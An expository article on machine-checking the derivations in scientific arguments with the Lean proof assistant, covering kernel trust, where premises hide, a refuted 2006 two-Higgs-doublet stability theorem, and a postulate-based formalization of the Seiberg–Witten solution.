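# Machine-checking the derivations in scientific and policy arguments while leaving the premises to human judgement

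## What a proof assistant checks and where premises enter

Arguments in science and public policy start from premises, which the author assumes, and reach a conclusion through a derivation, a chain of logical and mathematical steps. A premise may concern a fact (this particle has positive mass), someone's behaviour, or a value, such as how much weight to give to people not yet born. Anyone who reviews such an argument has to check the steps and decide whether to accept the premises. Reviewers used to do both by reading, but a computer can now check the steps.

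A proof assistant is a program in which definitions, statements and proofs are written as code, and which checks mechanically that each proof establishes its statement. Well-known examples are Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems.

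Writing an argument in such a language is called formalization, and it used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in which AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. As formalization has become faster, researchers have begun to formalize arguments in physics, chemistry and economics. The premises of these arguments are claims about the world, so a reader needs more than a correct derivation.

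### A theorem about kinetic energy

Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, explain how a proof assistant works with a simple physics argument that a particle with positive mass cannot have negative kinetic energy. On paper, the proof takes one line. Kinetic energy is ½mv², the square of a real number is never negative, and m is positive, so the product is at least zero.

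In Lean the argument begins with a definition of a particle:

```
structure Particle where
  mass : ℝ
  velocity : ℝ
  mass_pos : 0 < mass
```

A structure bundles several items, its fields, into one object. Here `mass` and `velocity` are real numbers, and `mass_pos` is a proof that the mass exceeds zero. Nobody can construct a `Particle` without supplying that proof. A second definition sets `kineticEnergy` equal to ½mv², and then comes the claim:

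```
theorem kineticEnergy_nonneg (p : Particle) : 0 ≤ kineticEnergy p
```

The proof of this statement consists of three commands, called tactics in Lean. One replaces `kineticEnergy` with its formula, another retrieves the fact that the mass is positive, and the last combines the signs of the factors.

Lean can check proofs because it treats them as objects, and every object has a type. A mass, for example, has the type "real number". A proposition is also a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type (the Curry–Howard correspondence). A proof of "P implies Q" is then a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. A program can routinely check a proof by working out the object's type and comparing it with the statement.

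A small part of Lean, the kernel, does only this checking. Tactics build objects for the kernel to check, so according to Lean's manual, a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the whole system. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or a language model found it. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds that a small kernel language lets users extract a finished proof and verify it with a separate program.

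The kernel is still software, and it belongs to the trusted base, which is everything a reader must trust to believe a checked result. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and Lean accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the file exploited a missing check in the kernel, and the developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the file, because of an unrelated bug.

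In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura is more hopeful about the episode, because the false proof needed two bugs in two programs. By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). For a physicist or an economist this risk is real but minor, because fixing a kernel bug fixes it for every argument, while a doubtful premise has to be judged again in each argument that uses it.

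Krippendorf and colleagues separate three questions: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses the physical argument its author intended, and whether the assumptions suit the system under study. Only the first is mechanical, so even a flawless kernel would not settle the other two. For the particle, Lean confirms that 0 ≤ ½mv² follows from the definitions. A physicist has to read those definitions and decide whether charge and spin can be left out here. Whether the model fits a given beam of electrons depends on how fast they move. Near the speed of light, ½mv² is the wrong formula for their energy, though the theorem about the formula is still true.

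### Where a premise can sit

The kinetic-energy argument needs the premise that masses are positive, and Lean offers several places to put it.

The most conspicuous way for a premise to enter is the `axiom` command, which declares a statement true for a whole development without proof. Suppose the author deletes `mass_pos` from the structure, so that a particle is any pair of real numbers, and declares as an axiom that every particle has positive mass. Lean still accepts the theorem. But a pair with mass −1 now counts as a particle, so the axiom yields 0 < −1, and from that contradiction Lean can prove any statement. The premise was sensible physics, but it conflicted with an existing definition. Lean's *Axioms* chapter warns that the system cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, and Krippendorf and colleagues discourage using the command for physical assumptions.

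It is safer for the author to write the premise into the theorem as a hypothesis, as in "for all real m and v, if 0 < m, then 0 ≤ ½mv²". The theorem is then explicitly conditional on the premise and implies nothing about a mass of −1.

The original code instead puts the premise in a field of the structure. The logical effect is the same, but the theorem refers only to "a `Particle`", so a reader must look up the structure to see what that involves.

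Premises are least visible when they enter through definitions. Defining kinetic energy as ½mv² assumes that speeds are far below that of light, and defining velocity as a single real number confines the particle to one dimension. These definitions rely on others, which may be surprising. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of 2026 course notes, points out that Mathlib's real functions have values everywhere, so that x/0 = 0 and log 0 = 0. A formula therefore has a value even when its denominator is zero and a physicist would call it undefined. A definition can also contain the result that is later apparently derived from it. Krippendorf and colleagues describe theorems whose names suggest a physical identity but whose proofs only unfold a definition that already contains it.

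Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other results. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a finished proof should show at most three standard axioms: `propext` (equivalent propositions are equal), `Quot.sound` (a rule for treating related objects as the same) and `Classical.choice` (a way of picking an element from any non-empty collection). If `sorryAx` appears, part of the proof is missing, because `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Any other name indicates an axiom that somebody added or a calculation that the kernel did not check.

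That list omits premises in hypotheses, fields and definitions. In Young's thread *What lean can't do* (2022), on the Lean users' forum, Yakov Pechersky demonstrates this in two lines with a lemma that assumes 1 = 2 and concludes 3 = 4. `#print axioms` reports no axioms for it. This is correct, because "If 1 = 2, then 3 = 4" is a true conditional that can be proved without any unproved assumption. The absurd premise is in the lemma's statement, where a reader can find it.

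Scientific authors who follow the advice to write their assumptions as hypotheses get a clean axiom report, however many assumptions they make and however doubtful those are. The report is good evidence that the proof has no gaps, but it doesn't list these assumptions. To find them, somebody has to read the theorem's statement and every definition it uses.

For proofs from untrusted sources, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, the Lean Language Reference recommends a program called `comparator`. The reader writes a file containing only the statements to be proved. The program then confirms that a submitted proof establishes exactly those statements, using the same definitions and only the permitted axioms. It can also check the proof with several kernels. The manual lists human error in the reader's file among the remaining assumptions, so a person still has to check that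 the file states what was intended.

Krippendorf and colleagues name two ways people can still come to trust a definition. Someone other than the author can review it, and people can reuse it to prove further facts that would probably fail if it were wrong. For kinetic energy, they might prove that it is zero at rest and quadruples when the velocity doubles. These proofs work much like software tests. They would catch a missing square, but not a missing relativistic correction unless someone thought to check high speeds.

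### Validity, soundness and contradiction

In logic, an argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false (*Logic and Probability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A proof assistant certifies that an argument is valid, but it does not check whether the premises are true of the world.

"Sound" has a second use, which explains the phrase "soundness bug". *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2018), written for economists, distinguishes between a conclusion that follows from premises, because it is true under every interpretation that makes them true, and a conclusion that can be derived from them with a fixed set of rules. A typical rule is modus ponens, which infers B from A and "A implies B". A set of rules is sound if it yields only conclusions that follow from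 the premises. The Collatz bug was a failure of soundness in this sense. A kernel that is sound in this sense will still certify an unsound argument, one with a false premise, if its steps are valid.

In the extreme case, where the premises contradict each other, an argument is valid whatever it concludes, because no situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. The inference rules give the same result. From A, one can infer "A or B". If the premises also include "not A", B follows, and B can be any sentence. In Lean's *Axioms* chapter, a single axiom asserting a falsehood yields a one-line proof that 2 = 5.

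Real contradictions are harder to spot. *Lecture 6* gives a theorem that looks like the fact that primes above 2 are odd, but adds the hypothesis that the prime p equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem is vacuous, meaning it applies to no numbers, but Lean still accepts it. A similar contradiction can slip unnoticed into a long list of physical postulates.

We can show that premises are consistent by exhibiting a model, an example that satisfies all of them together. For the particle, whose mass must be positive, a mass of 1 and a velocity of 0 will do, along with a proof that 0 < 1. If the premises contained a contradiction, we could derive two opposite statements from them by sound rules, and both would have to be true of this particle, which is impossible. The kernel can check the model like any other construction, so once somebody has found one, this part of the review is mechanical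 too. If we add a field requiring the mass to be negative as well, the premises contradict each other and no particle can be built, so Lean will accept a proof that every particle has a kinetic energy of exactly seven.

Lean can accept a theorem without a model of its assumptions. Krippendorf and colleagues observe that stating assumptions as hypotheses separates proving their consequences from showing that anything satisfies them, and that an author can easily do the first and forget the second. Even when an author provides a model, it shows only that the premises can hold together, not that they are true of electrons or bidders. It also depends on the mathematics used to build it. For example, de Moura's account of the new kernels describes one, con-leche, that comes with a proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory, assuming set theory is itself consistent.

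### How doubt passes from premises to conclusion

Most premises in science and policy are neither certain nor absurd, and a valid derivation passes their doubts on. The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how much. Define the uncertainty U of a statement as the probability that it is false. Then the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion C is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

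U(C) ≤ U(P₁) + U(P₂) + … + U(Pₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Patrick Suppes with the first proof, in 1966. The result holds because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities.

Take an argument with eight premises, each 95% likely to be true, and a derivation that a careful reviewer thinks has a 10% chance of containing a mistake. The correctness of the derivation then acts as a ninth premise. (Strictly, probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so the 10% measures the reviewer's doubt about unchecked work.) The guaranteed probability of the conclusion is

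- before the check: 1 − (8 × 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.50
- after the check: 1 − (8 × 0.05) = 0.60

These figures are lower bounds. The conclusion may well be more probable, since it can be true for reasons unrelated to the argument. Raising the bounds requires further information, because if the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them, some assignment of probabilities reaches the bound exactly. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), do not assume that errors are independent, because they regard independence as itself an inductive assumption. A reviewer who assumed independence would get about 0.60 before the check and 0.66 after.

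Either way, most of the doubt comes from the premises. With the derivation certified, raising the probability of each premise from 95% to 99% would lift the guarantee from 0.60 to 0.92. With twenty essential premises at 95%, the guarantee is zero even if the derivation is perfect.

Weakening the conclusion can also help. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion "exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on every answer, but "at least 600 are Democrats" still holds if 29 of those 629 people answered falsely, so no individual answer is essential to it. Removing a premise that the derivation never needed also raises the floor, by 0.05 in the example above.

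The figure of 0.60 assumes that the formal statement means what the original argument meant, so the chance of a mistranslation must be added to the sum. If the reviewer puts that chance at 5%, the guarantee drops to 0.55, and at 10% the whole gain from the check is lost.

### Two views of what is left

People who work with proof assistants accept this division of labour but disagree about what it does for a human reviewer.

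One view, the narrowing view, is that machine checking spares people the long and tiring work of verifying a derivation and leaves them to judge only the statement, its hypotheses, the definitions and any added axioms. Krippendorf and colleagues expect it to free physicists for interpretation and exploration, and they value formalization partly because it requires assumptions to be explicit. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, runs to 13 million lines, but the statement fits on one. A reader who trusts the kernel and the meaning of the symbols needs to read only that line to know what has been proved.

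The relocation view is that the hard part moves into the premises and their formal wording, so that the human's job "moves upstream", as *Lecture 6* puts it. Even a one-line formal statement can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's theorem that reads correctly but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. There may also be a lot to read. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions behind the statement came to around 5,600 lines, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of the crucial ones. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) goes further and argues that a checked machine translation may offer no confidence in the original text.

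Xena adds that the existence of a proof is the best evidence that the classification theorem is worded correctly, since a garbled version would probably be false and so unprovable. This evidence is weaker in science and policy, where authors assume much of what they need. Paulson, writing about the foundations of mathematics, quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". A mistaken assumption about nature or behaviour need not block a proof and may well make it easier.

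Both views can be right, but about different arguments. Which one is right depends largely on how many premises there are, how much code a reader must understand to know what they mean, and whether they can be read by the people able to judge them, who are usually physicists or economists and not Lean programmers.

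## A Higgs potential theorem that failed when it was formalized

Research papers contain harder derivations than the one in the kinetic-energy example, which nobody doubted. In March 2026 Joseph Tooby-Smith, of the University of Bath, reported that the main theorem of a widely cited 2006 paper on the Higgs field is false. He found the error while formalizing the paper for Physlib, a shared Lean library for physics, and had chosen that paper because it looked safe. As far as he knows, this is the first non-trivial error in a physics paper found through formalization.

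Physlib is meant to do for physics what Mathlib does for mathematics, but it does not rest on a single set of axioms for all of physics. Krippendorf and colleagues, including Tooby-Smith, explain that contributors choose where an argument begins. They can work inside an established axiomatic framework, or take the equations of a particular model as given and formalize the reasoning from there. The second choice is useful even if nobody has derived the model from a deeper theory. Somebody can make that connection later, for instance by showing that the equations hold in a certain limit. Choosing well takes judgement, because narrow assumptions limit how widely a theorem can be used, while very general ones can require a lot of work before the calculation of interest. For the 2006 paper, the starting point was a formula for the energy of the Higgs field.

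### Why the energy needs a floor

The Higgs field fills space and gives elementary particles their mass. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, its value at each point is a doublet, which is a pair of complex numbers. The two Higgs doublet model adds a second doublet, and so predicts five Higgs particles instead of one. *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues) gives several reasons to take the model seriously. For example, the simplest supersymmetric extension of the Standard Model needs two doublets, and extra Higgs fields could help explain how the early universe came to have more matter than antimatter.

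The potential, V, gives the energy density of the field for each possible value of the doublets. Empty space corresponds to the lowest point of V. If V could fall without limit, there would be no lowest point, and the field could keep growing and releasing energy forever. Physicists therefore require the potential to be stable, or bounded below, meaning that V never falls below some number c.

This is easy to check with one doublet. Let x be the squared size of the doublet, which is never negative. The potential has the form ax + bx², and the second term dominates when x is large. If b is positive, the potential eventually rises, and if b is negative, it falls without limit. If b is zero, the potential is stable as long as a is not negative.

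Two doublets contain eight real numbers, and the general potential has 14 parameters. Maniatis and colleagues made it manageable by using the symmetries of the theory, which imply that V depends on only four quantities. One is K₀, the combined squared size of the two doublets. The other three form a vector k = (k₁, k₂, k₃) of length at most 1, which describes how the doublets compare in size and how closely they line up. In these terms

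V = K₀ J₂(k) + K₀² J₄(k)

where J₂(k) = ξ₀ + ξ·k and J₄(k) = η₀₀ + 2η·k + k·Ek. The Greek letters and the symmetric matrix E hold the 14 parameters. J₂ comes from the terms that are quadratic in the fields and J₄ from the quartic ones. For any fixed k, this is the one-doublet formula again, with J₂ in place of a and J₄ in place of b.

### Condition C and the counterexample

The natural next step is to apply the one-doublet rule to every k. Tooby-Smith calls the result condition C: for all k of length at most 1,

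J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0.

The 2006 paper treated this as equivalent to stability. That equivalence would have let a physicist test a model without looking for a bound c, because condition C does not mention one. Theorem 1 turned condition C into a finite procedure. J₄ takes its lowest value at one of its stationary points, and Maniatis and colleagues showed how to find its values at all of them by evaluating a single function at no more than ten numbers. Where the lowest value was zero, the procedure also tested J₂.

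The error concerns the order of two quantifiers. Stability requires a single lower bound c that works for every k. Condition C guarantees only that each k has its own lower bound, and those bounds may be arbitrarily low as k varies. The two claims are easy to confuse in ordinary prose. In Lean, anyone proving that a potential is stable has to supply c first and then show that it works for all k, and condition C gives no way to construct such a c.

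Tooby-Smith's counterexample is the potential

V = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴

where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the doublets. He thought many readers would take it to be stable. In the reduced variables, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². Since J₄ is a square, it is never negative, and it is zero only when k₁ = 1. But k has length at most 1, so in that case k₂ must be 0, and J₂ is 0 as well. Condition C therefore holds.

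Now let k approach that point along the path k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0), with θ small and positive. These vectors have length exactly 1, so they are allowed, and they describe two doublets that are identical except for a phase difference of θ. On this path

V = −K₀ sin θ + K₀² (1 − cos θ)²

For a fixed θ this is a parabola in K₀. Completing the square gives its lowest value, −sin²θ / 4(1 − cos θ)², which it reaches at K₀ = sin θ / 2(1 − cos θ)².

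| θ | K₀ at the lowest point | Lowest value of V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | about −0.84 |
| 0.1 | about 2,000 | about −99.8 |
| 0.01 | about 2,000,000 | about −10,000 |

For small θ the lowest value is close to −1/θ², so V has no lower bound. At θ = 0, V is zero however large the fields become. The finite procedure in Theorem 1 checks that point and finds two harmless zeros, but the instability occurs as θ approaches 0. A numerical scan could easily miss it too, because the potential has a finite minimum over any finite set of directions, and only a finer grid would show that the minimum had dropped.

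Lean's kernel accepted a proof that some potential satisfies condition C and is unstable. Tooby-Smith did not formalize the link between condition C and Theorem 1 of the 2006 paper, which he treated as a reworking of that condition, because he thought that doing so would add little. A person therefore had to read the paper and decide what the theorem meant. This question of faithfulness can be a serious weakness in a formal proof that a result is correct, but it matters much less for an error of this kind. Once Lean has helped to find a counterexample, a reader can put θ = 0.01 into the formula and check it with a calculator, without trusting any formal definitions.

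### The repair

The corrected condition brings the bound back. A potential is stable if and only if there is a number c ≥ 0 such that, for every k of length at most 1, J₄(k) ≥ 0 and, wherever J₂(k) is negative,

J₂(k)² ≤ 4c J₄(k).

Where J₂ is negative and J₄ positive, the lowest value of V in the direction k is −J₂²/4J₄, so the inequality just requires that V not fall below −c in any direction. In the counterexample, J₂²/4J₄ grows without limit, so no c satisfies the inequality. According to Tooby-Smith, it is an open question whether a simpler test exists.

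Physlib proves the corrected condition through a chain of equivalences that starts from a definition of stability in terms of the doublets, passes to K₀ and k, and ends with the inequality above. The kernel has checked every step, so anyone using the condition can rely on it. As the narrowing view holds, this leaves a physicist with a short list to read, namely the definitions of the potential and of stability. The physicist can skip the change of variables, where someone checking a proof on paper would have to look for mistakes.

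Maniatis and colleagues accepted the correction. In a revised version of their paper, they thank Tooby-Smith, add the missing condition, and state that the error affects only what they call the marginal case. They distinguish three kinds of potential that pass condition C:

- In the strong case, J₄ is positive for every k.
- In the weak case, J₄ is zero for some k, but J₂ is positive wherever that happens.
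- In the marginal case, J₄ and J₂ are both zero for at least one k.

Strong potentials are bounded below because the permitted vectors k form a closed ball, and a continuous function on a closed ball attains its minimum. If J₄ is positive everywhere, its minimum is positive, which gives the potential a single lower bound that holds in every direction. A similar argument covers the weak case, since J₂ is still positive near any point where J₄ vanishes. In the marginal case, J₄ can shrink towards zero while J₂ is negative, so the argument fails. The revised Theorem 1 no longer decides marginal cases by itself and leaves them to the new inequality.

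The damage to the physics seems small. Condition C is still necessary for stability, so anyone who used it to reject a potential was right, and only the acceptance of marginal potentials is in doubt. Neither of the paper's worked examples depends on marginal potentials, since the model by Gunion and colleagues uses the strong condition and the supersymmetric model uses the weak one. A potential is marginal only if the lowest value of J₄ is exactly zero and J₂ is exactly zero at the same point, and parameters picked at random would almost never satisfy both conditions. But the marginal case can't be dismissed altogether, because in the supersymmetric model the structure of the theory makes J₄ vanish in some directions, which leaves only the condition on J₂ to chance.

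Experiments will have to establish whether nature has two Higgs doublets. Physicists at CERN found one Higgs boson in 2012, and two doublets would mean there are four more. The 2006 analysis also assumes the gauge symmetry of the Standard Model and leaves out quantum corrections, which Maniatis and colleagues say will in general modify the stability conditions. They justify this classical analysis by citing earlier work that found classical stability necessary for a consistent quantum theory. A physicist deciding whether to use the model still has to weigh all of these premises. Tooby-Smith took them as his starting point and found the mistake in the mathematics derived from them.

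### How many other papers would fail?

This was one of the first physics papers that anyone had tried to formalize, so Tooby-Smith wonders how many others would fail the same test. He chose a paper that seemed sound and that physicists had been citing for twenty years, so the error is stronger evidence about the rest of the literature than if he had gone looking for a shaky argument.

Still, we can't tell from one failure whether 5% or 50% of physics papers contain an error like this, since even at the lower rate a randomly chosen paper would have a one in twenty chance of containing one. This paper also wasn't chosen at random. It is heavy on algebra and states a general theorem covering every case, including the edge cases, so it has more places to fail than a more typical physics paper, which might claim only that a formula works for realistic values.

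Krippendorf and colleagues, reviewing the field in October 2026, list other formalizations in optics, special relativity, thermodynamics and quantum field theory. The Higgs result is the only false theorem they describe. This does not settle the matter either, because much of the formalized material is standard and has been reworked by many people, unlike the average research paper.

One of their cases is a fairer comparison, because it is also a research-level result with a flawed proof. The generalized quantum Stein's lemma is about distinguishing many copies of a particular quantum state from a set of alternatives, such as all states without entanglement. It gives the rate at which the chance of a mistake falls as the number of copies grows. People had already found a gap in the original proof, and others had corrected it, before Alex Meiburg, Leonardo Lessa and Rodolfo Soldati formalized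 the lemma in Lean in 2025. They confirmed the corrected proof and found some further minor imprecisions.

So human readers found the main problem with the Stein's lemma proof, and formalization found the one in the Higgs paper. The Stein's lemma proof had a gap, meaning that its published steps did not establish the lemma, although the lemma was true. The Higgs theorem was false as stated. An estimate of how often physicists get derivations wrong would need separate counts for gaps, false theorems, and errors that alter a result somebody has used. On present evidence, the Higgs error may not be one of these last errors.

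A much larger survey appeared in November 2026, when a post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examined how the audit reached that number. The audit had screened about 50,000 papers, but mostly for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and chatbot-written text, and had found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer reading of 659 papers, an average of about 1.3 per paper. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, to look at a few of the claims about papers he knew, and many of the supposed errors turned out to be mistakes by the AI.

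The first item on the audit's list concerned a paper's claim that its simulated galaxies matched observations of how galaxies' chemical composition changes over time. Torrey thought "match" was perhaps generous, but he found evidence for the claim and did not consider it an error. The audit's proposed correction relied on a single calibration that astronomers generally avoid. The disagreement is over how to weigh data, so no proof assistant could have resolved it. The audit mixed such judgements with alleged mistakes in derivations. Unlike Tooby-Smith, who had to make only one accusation and could prove it, the audit had no kernel to check its accusations, so experts had to go through them one at a time.

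Drawing papers at random from a field, formalizing their main derivations and publishing every outcome, including the papers that pass, would give a better estimate. Faster formalization is making such a survey practical, although, as Krippendorf and colleagues point out, an expert still has to choose the definitions and work out what each paper claims. In physics, working out the claims can be the hardest part, because authors seldom state their results as definitions and theorems. The 2006 paper was unusual in having a numbered theorem that could be shown to be false.

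## The Seiberg–Witten solution derived from a list of physical postulates

Physicists accept many unproved results because the parts of the argument fit together, separate calculations give the same answer, or experiments agree with it. In *Axioms for physical reasoning*, Douglas (2026) wrote the physical premises of one such argument, the derivation of the Seiberg–Witten solution, as a short list and used Lean to check that the conclusion follows from them.

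Michael Douglas, a physicist at Harvard, had been considering something like this since at least 2019, when he asked in his talk *Physics and Formal Methods* whether formalization could rest on anything other than mathematical foundations. His other recent project, *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026), translated into Lean the construction of a free quantum field theory, meaning one whose particles do not interact. That project was more conventional because mathematicians already had a rigorous proof to translate, whereas no such proof exists for the argument in the newer paper.

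### What the solution claims

Yang–Mills theories describe forces such as the one that binds quarks together. At low energies this force becomes strong, and the usual way of calculating, by adding smaller and smaller corrections, stops working. In 1994 Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten found an exact low-energy solution for a Yang–Mills theory with an extra symmetry, called N=2 supersymmetry. This theory does not describe our world, but exact solutions of this kind are rare.

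In the simplest case, called SU(2), empty space can be in any of a family of states, each labelled by a complex number u. In each state the low-energy physics resembles electromagnetism, and the strength of the force depends on u. A complex number τ, called the coupling, encodes that strength, with a larger imaginary part meaning a weaker force. Solving the theory means finding τ for every u.

Seiberg and Witten's answer comes from geometry. Take the equation

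y² = (x² − u)² − Λ⁴

where Λ is a fixed energy scale. If x and y are complex, the solutions form a surface shaped like a doughnut (after adding points at infinity). Integrals around the doughnut's two loops are called periods, and τ is a ratio of two of them, so it describes the doughnut's shape. As u varies, the shape changes and τ changes with it.

The doughnut pinches when two roots of the right-hand side coincide. The roots are ±√(u + Λ²) and ±√(u − Λ²), so this happens only at u = Λ² and u = −Λ². A magnetic monopole becomes massless at u = Λ², and a dyon, which carries both electric and magnetic charge, becomes massless at u = −Λ².

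Physicists trust this answer largely because three methods give it: approximate calculation where the force is weak, a separate sum over quantum effects called instantons, and the geometry of the curve. Mathematicians have proved that the instanton sum gives the same function as the curve, but not that either one describes the quantum theory, because nobody has rigorously constructed that theory.

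In July 2026 Douglas considered such a construction out of reach. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, according to 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026). The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, describes the wider result as covering quantum chromodynamics (the theory of quarks) and completions of the Standard Model. The N=2 supersymmetric theory is not among these, so the Seiberg–Witten solution still rests on physical argument, although a proof looks less remote than it did in July.

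### Keeping the physics out of the axioms

Douglas separates two kinds of assumption in his formalization. Mathematical axioms are classical theorems that Mathlib does not yet contain, and he declares them with Lean's `axiom` command. Physical postulates are claims about the quantum theory, and he writes them as hypotheses in the theorems that depend on them.

The mathematical axioms and physical postulates are separate because they call for different kinds of trust. Anyone with enough time can replace a mathematical axiom with a proof. In the free-field project, Douglas and his colleagues assumed Minlos' theorem in their first release and proved it in their second. A physicist has to judge a physical postulate, at least until someone derives it from something more fundamental.

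To keep physics from entering the mathematics unnoticed, Douglas allows no physical vocabulary in the mathematical axioms. A dictionary of definitions connects the physical terms to the mathematics. For example, it defines the "effective coupling" as a ratio of periods, and the beta function, which describes how a force's strength changes with energy, as a derivative of that ratio. Given these definitions, how the coupling varies where the force is weak (u·dτ/du approaches i/π) is a theorem of pure mathematics, so a physicist who objects to it has to object to a definition.

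The eight physical postulates, H0 to H7, refer to two functions, a and a_D, that determine particle masses. The lightest particle with electric charge p and magnetic charge q has mass |pa + qa_D|.

| | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| H0 | The low-energy theory consists of a, a_D, τ and a lattice of electric and magnetic charges |
| H1 | One function F, the prepotential, fixes a_D and τ in terms of a, and τ has a positive imaginary part |
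| H2 | Where the low-energy theory breaks down, a charged particle has become massless |
| H3 | A trip around such a point relabels the charges, in a way that the massless particle's charge determines |
| H4 | Descriptions that differ over which charges count as "electric" fit together consistently |
| H5 | A discrete symmetry acts on the states of empty space and carries singular points to singular points |
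| H6 | Where the force is weak, F is a known expression plus a series of instanton corrections |
| H7 | Changing Λ changes F only in certain prescribed ways |

Douglas says that all eight postulates should follow from N=2 supersymmetry, the choice of SU(2) and the requirement that probabilities make sense. Some of those derivations look easy. H2, for example, rests on the rule that a particle's mass can never be less than a quantity fixed by its charges. Proving this rule is a matter of finite-dimensional linear algebra, which he thinks Mathlib could already support. Other derivations would need much new library code, and the existence of the theory would remain an assumption.

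The SU(2) case has five mathematical axioms. Two concern a covering of the complex plane with two points removed, two are identities for Jacobi's theta functions, and one is Jacobi's inversion theorem for elliptic integrals. All five are in textbooks. Douglas has chosen to leave them unproved because proving them would build up the library but add little to his point.

For the main uniqueness theorem, Lean's axiom report lists the three standard axioms and the two about the covering. According to *seiberg-witten*, the project's code repository, a run of `comparator` in July confirmed this. The report cannot identify the physical inputs to Douglas's own theorems, because he put them in the theorems' statements, although he writes in his introduction that it identifies exactly which physical inputs a result depends on. In places he also uses "trusted base" for the axioms alone, although H0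 to H7 belong to it too and are the part most open to doubt.

### Existence and uniqueness

Lean has checked that a coupling with the required properties exists, at least on some open region of the u-plane. Douglas constructs it from two classical elliptic integrals. Lean has also checked that it is unique, up to a change in which charges count as electric and which as magnetic.

The uniqueness proof depends on the modular function λ, which nineteenth-century mathematicians studied for other reasons. It takes any complex number with a positive imaginary part and returns a complex number that is never 0 or 1. Two inputs τ and τ′ give the same output exactly when

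τ′ = (ατ + β)/(γτ + δ)

for some integers with αδ − βγ = 1, α and δ odd, and β and γ even. These transformations form a group called Γ(2). In physical terms, each of them relabels electric and magnetic charges.

The physical hypotheses force any acceptable coupling to satisfy

λ(τ(u)) = 2Λ²/(u + Λ²).

The right-hand side equals 1 at the monopole point (u = Λ²), becomes infinite at the dyon point (u = −Λ²), and approaches 0 as u becomes very large. So it reaches the three values that λ never takes (0, 1 and infinity) exactly at the three places where the low-energy theory is singular.

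Suppose that two couplings satisfy the equation. At each u, λ takes the same value on both, so some transformation in Γ(2) turns one into the other. Near any given point, a single transformation does this for all u. The identity theorem for analytic functions then shows that the same transformation works across the whole connected region. The facts about λ and the nearby points come from the two axioms about coverings, and Lean checks the rest.

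Douglas also tested whether the conditions behind the equation could be relaxed. The alternative formula 4Λ⁴/(u + Λ²)² meets every condition but one. It equals 1 at u = −3Λ², which would add a singular point that the theory doesn't have.

Formalization also clarified Seiberg and Witten's assumption that there is just one monopole–dyon pair. In the class of curves that Douglas considers, the behaviour of the charges around singular points, together with positivity, allows 2, 14, 26 and so on singular points, in steps of 12. He gives an explicit polynomial with 14, so no refinement of that argument could have settled the number. Adding H7, which limits how the curve can depend on Λ, leaves 2 as the only possibility.

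### When the premises were wrong

Douglas is unusually open about what went wrong. The kernel rejected any invalid step, and most of the mistakes he describes are in premises and definitions.

The first version treated a, a_D and τ as ordinary functions of u, with one value for each state of empty space. In the real solution, they come back with different values after a trip around a singular point, much as a square root changes sign after a trip around zero. The first version also allowed only a free theory, in which nothing interacts. Since τ has a positive imaginary part, the quantity (τ − i)/(τ + i) always has size less than 1. A bounded analytic function extends smoothly over isolated missing points, and one bounded on the entire plane is constant, so τ would have to be the same for every u. In the heading for this discussion, Douglas credits Lean's type system with refusing the falsehood,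 but by his own account the error was found in external review. The corrected version defines the functions on a many-layered space, where a trip around a singular point leads to a new layer, or sheet.

H3 was meant to constrain how a and a_D change on a trip around a singular point. In the first draft, it said only that there exists a map on the charges equal to a certain formula. This is trivially true because the formula defines such a map, so H3 placed no constraint on a and a_D.

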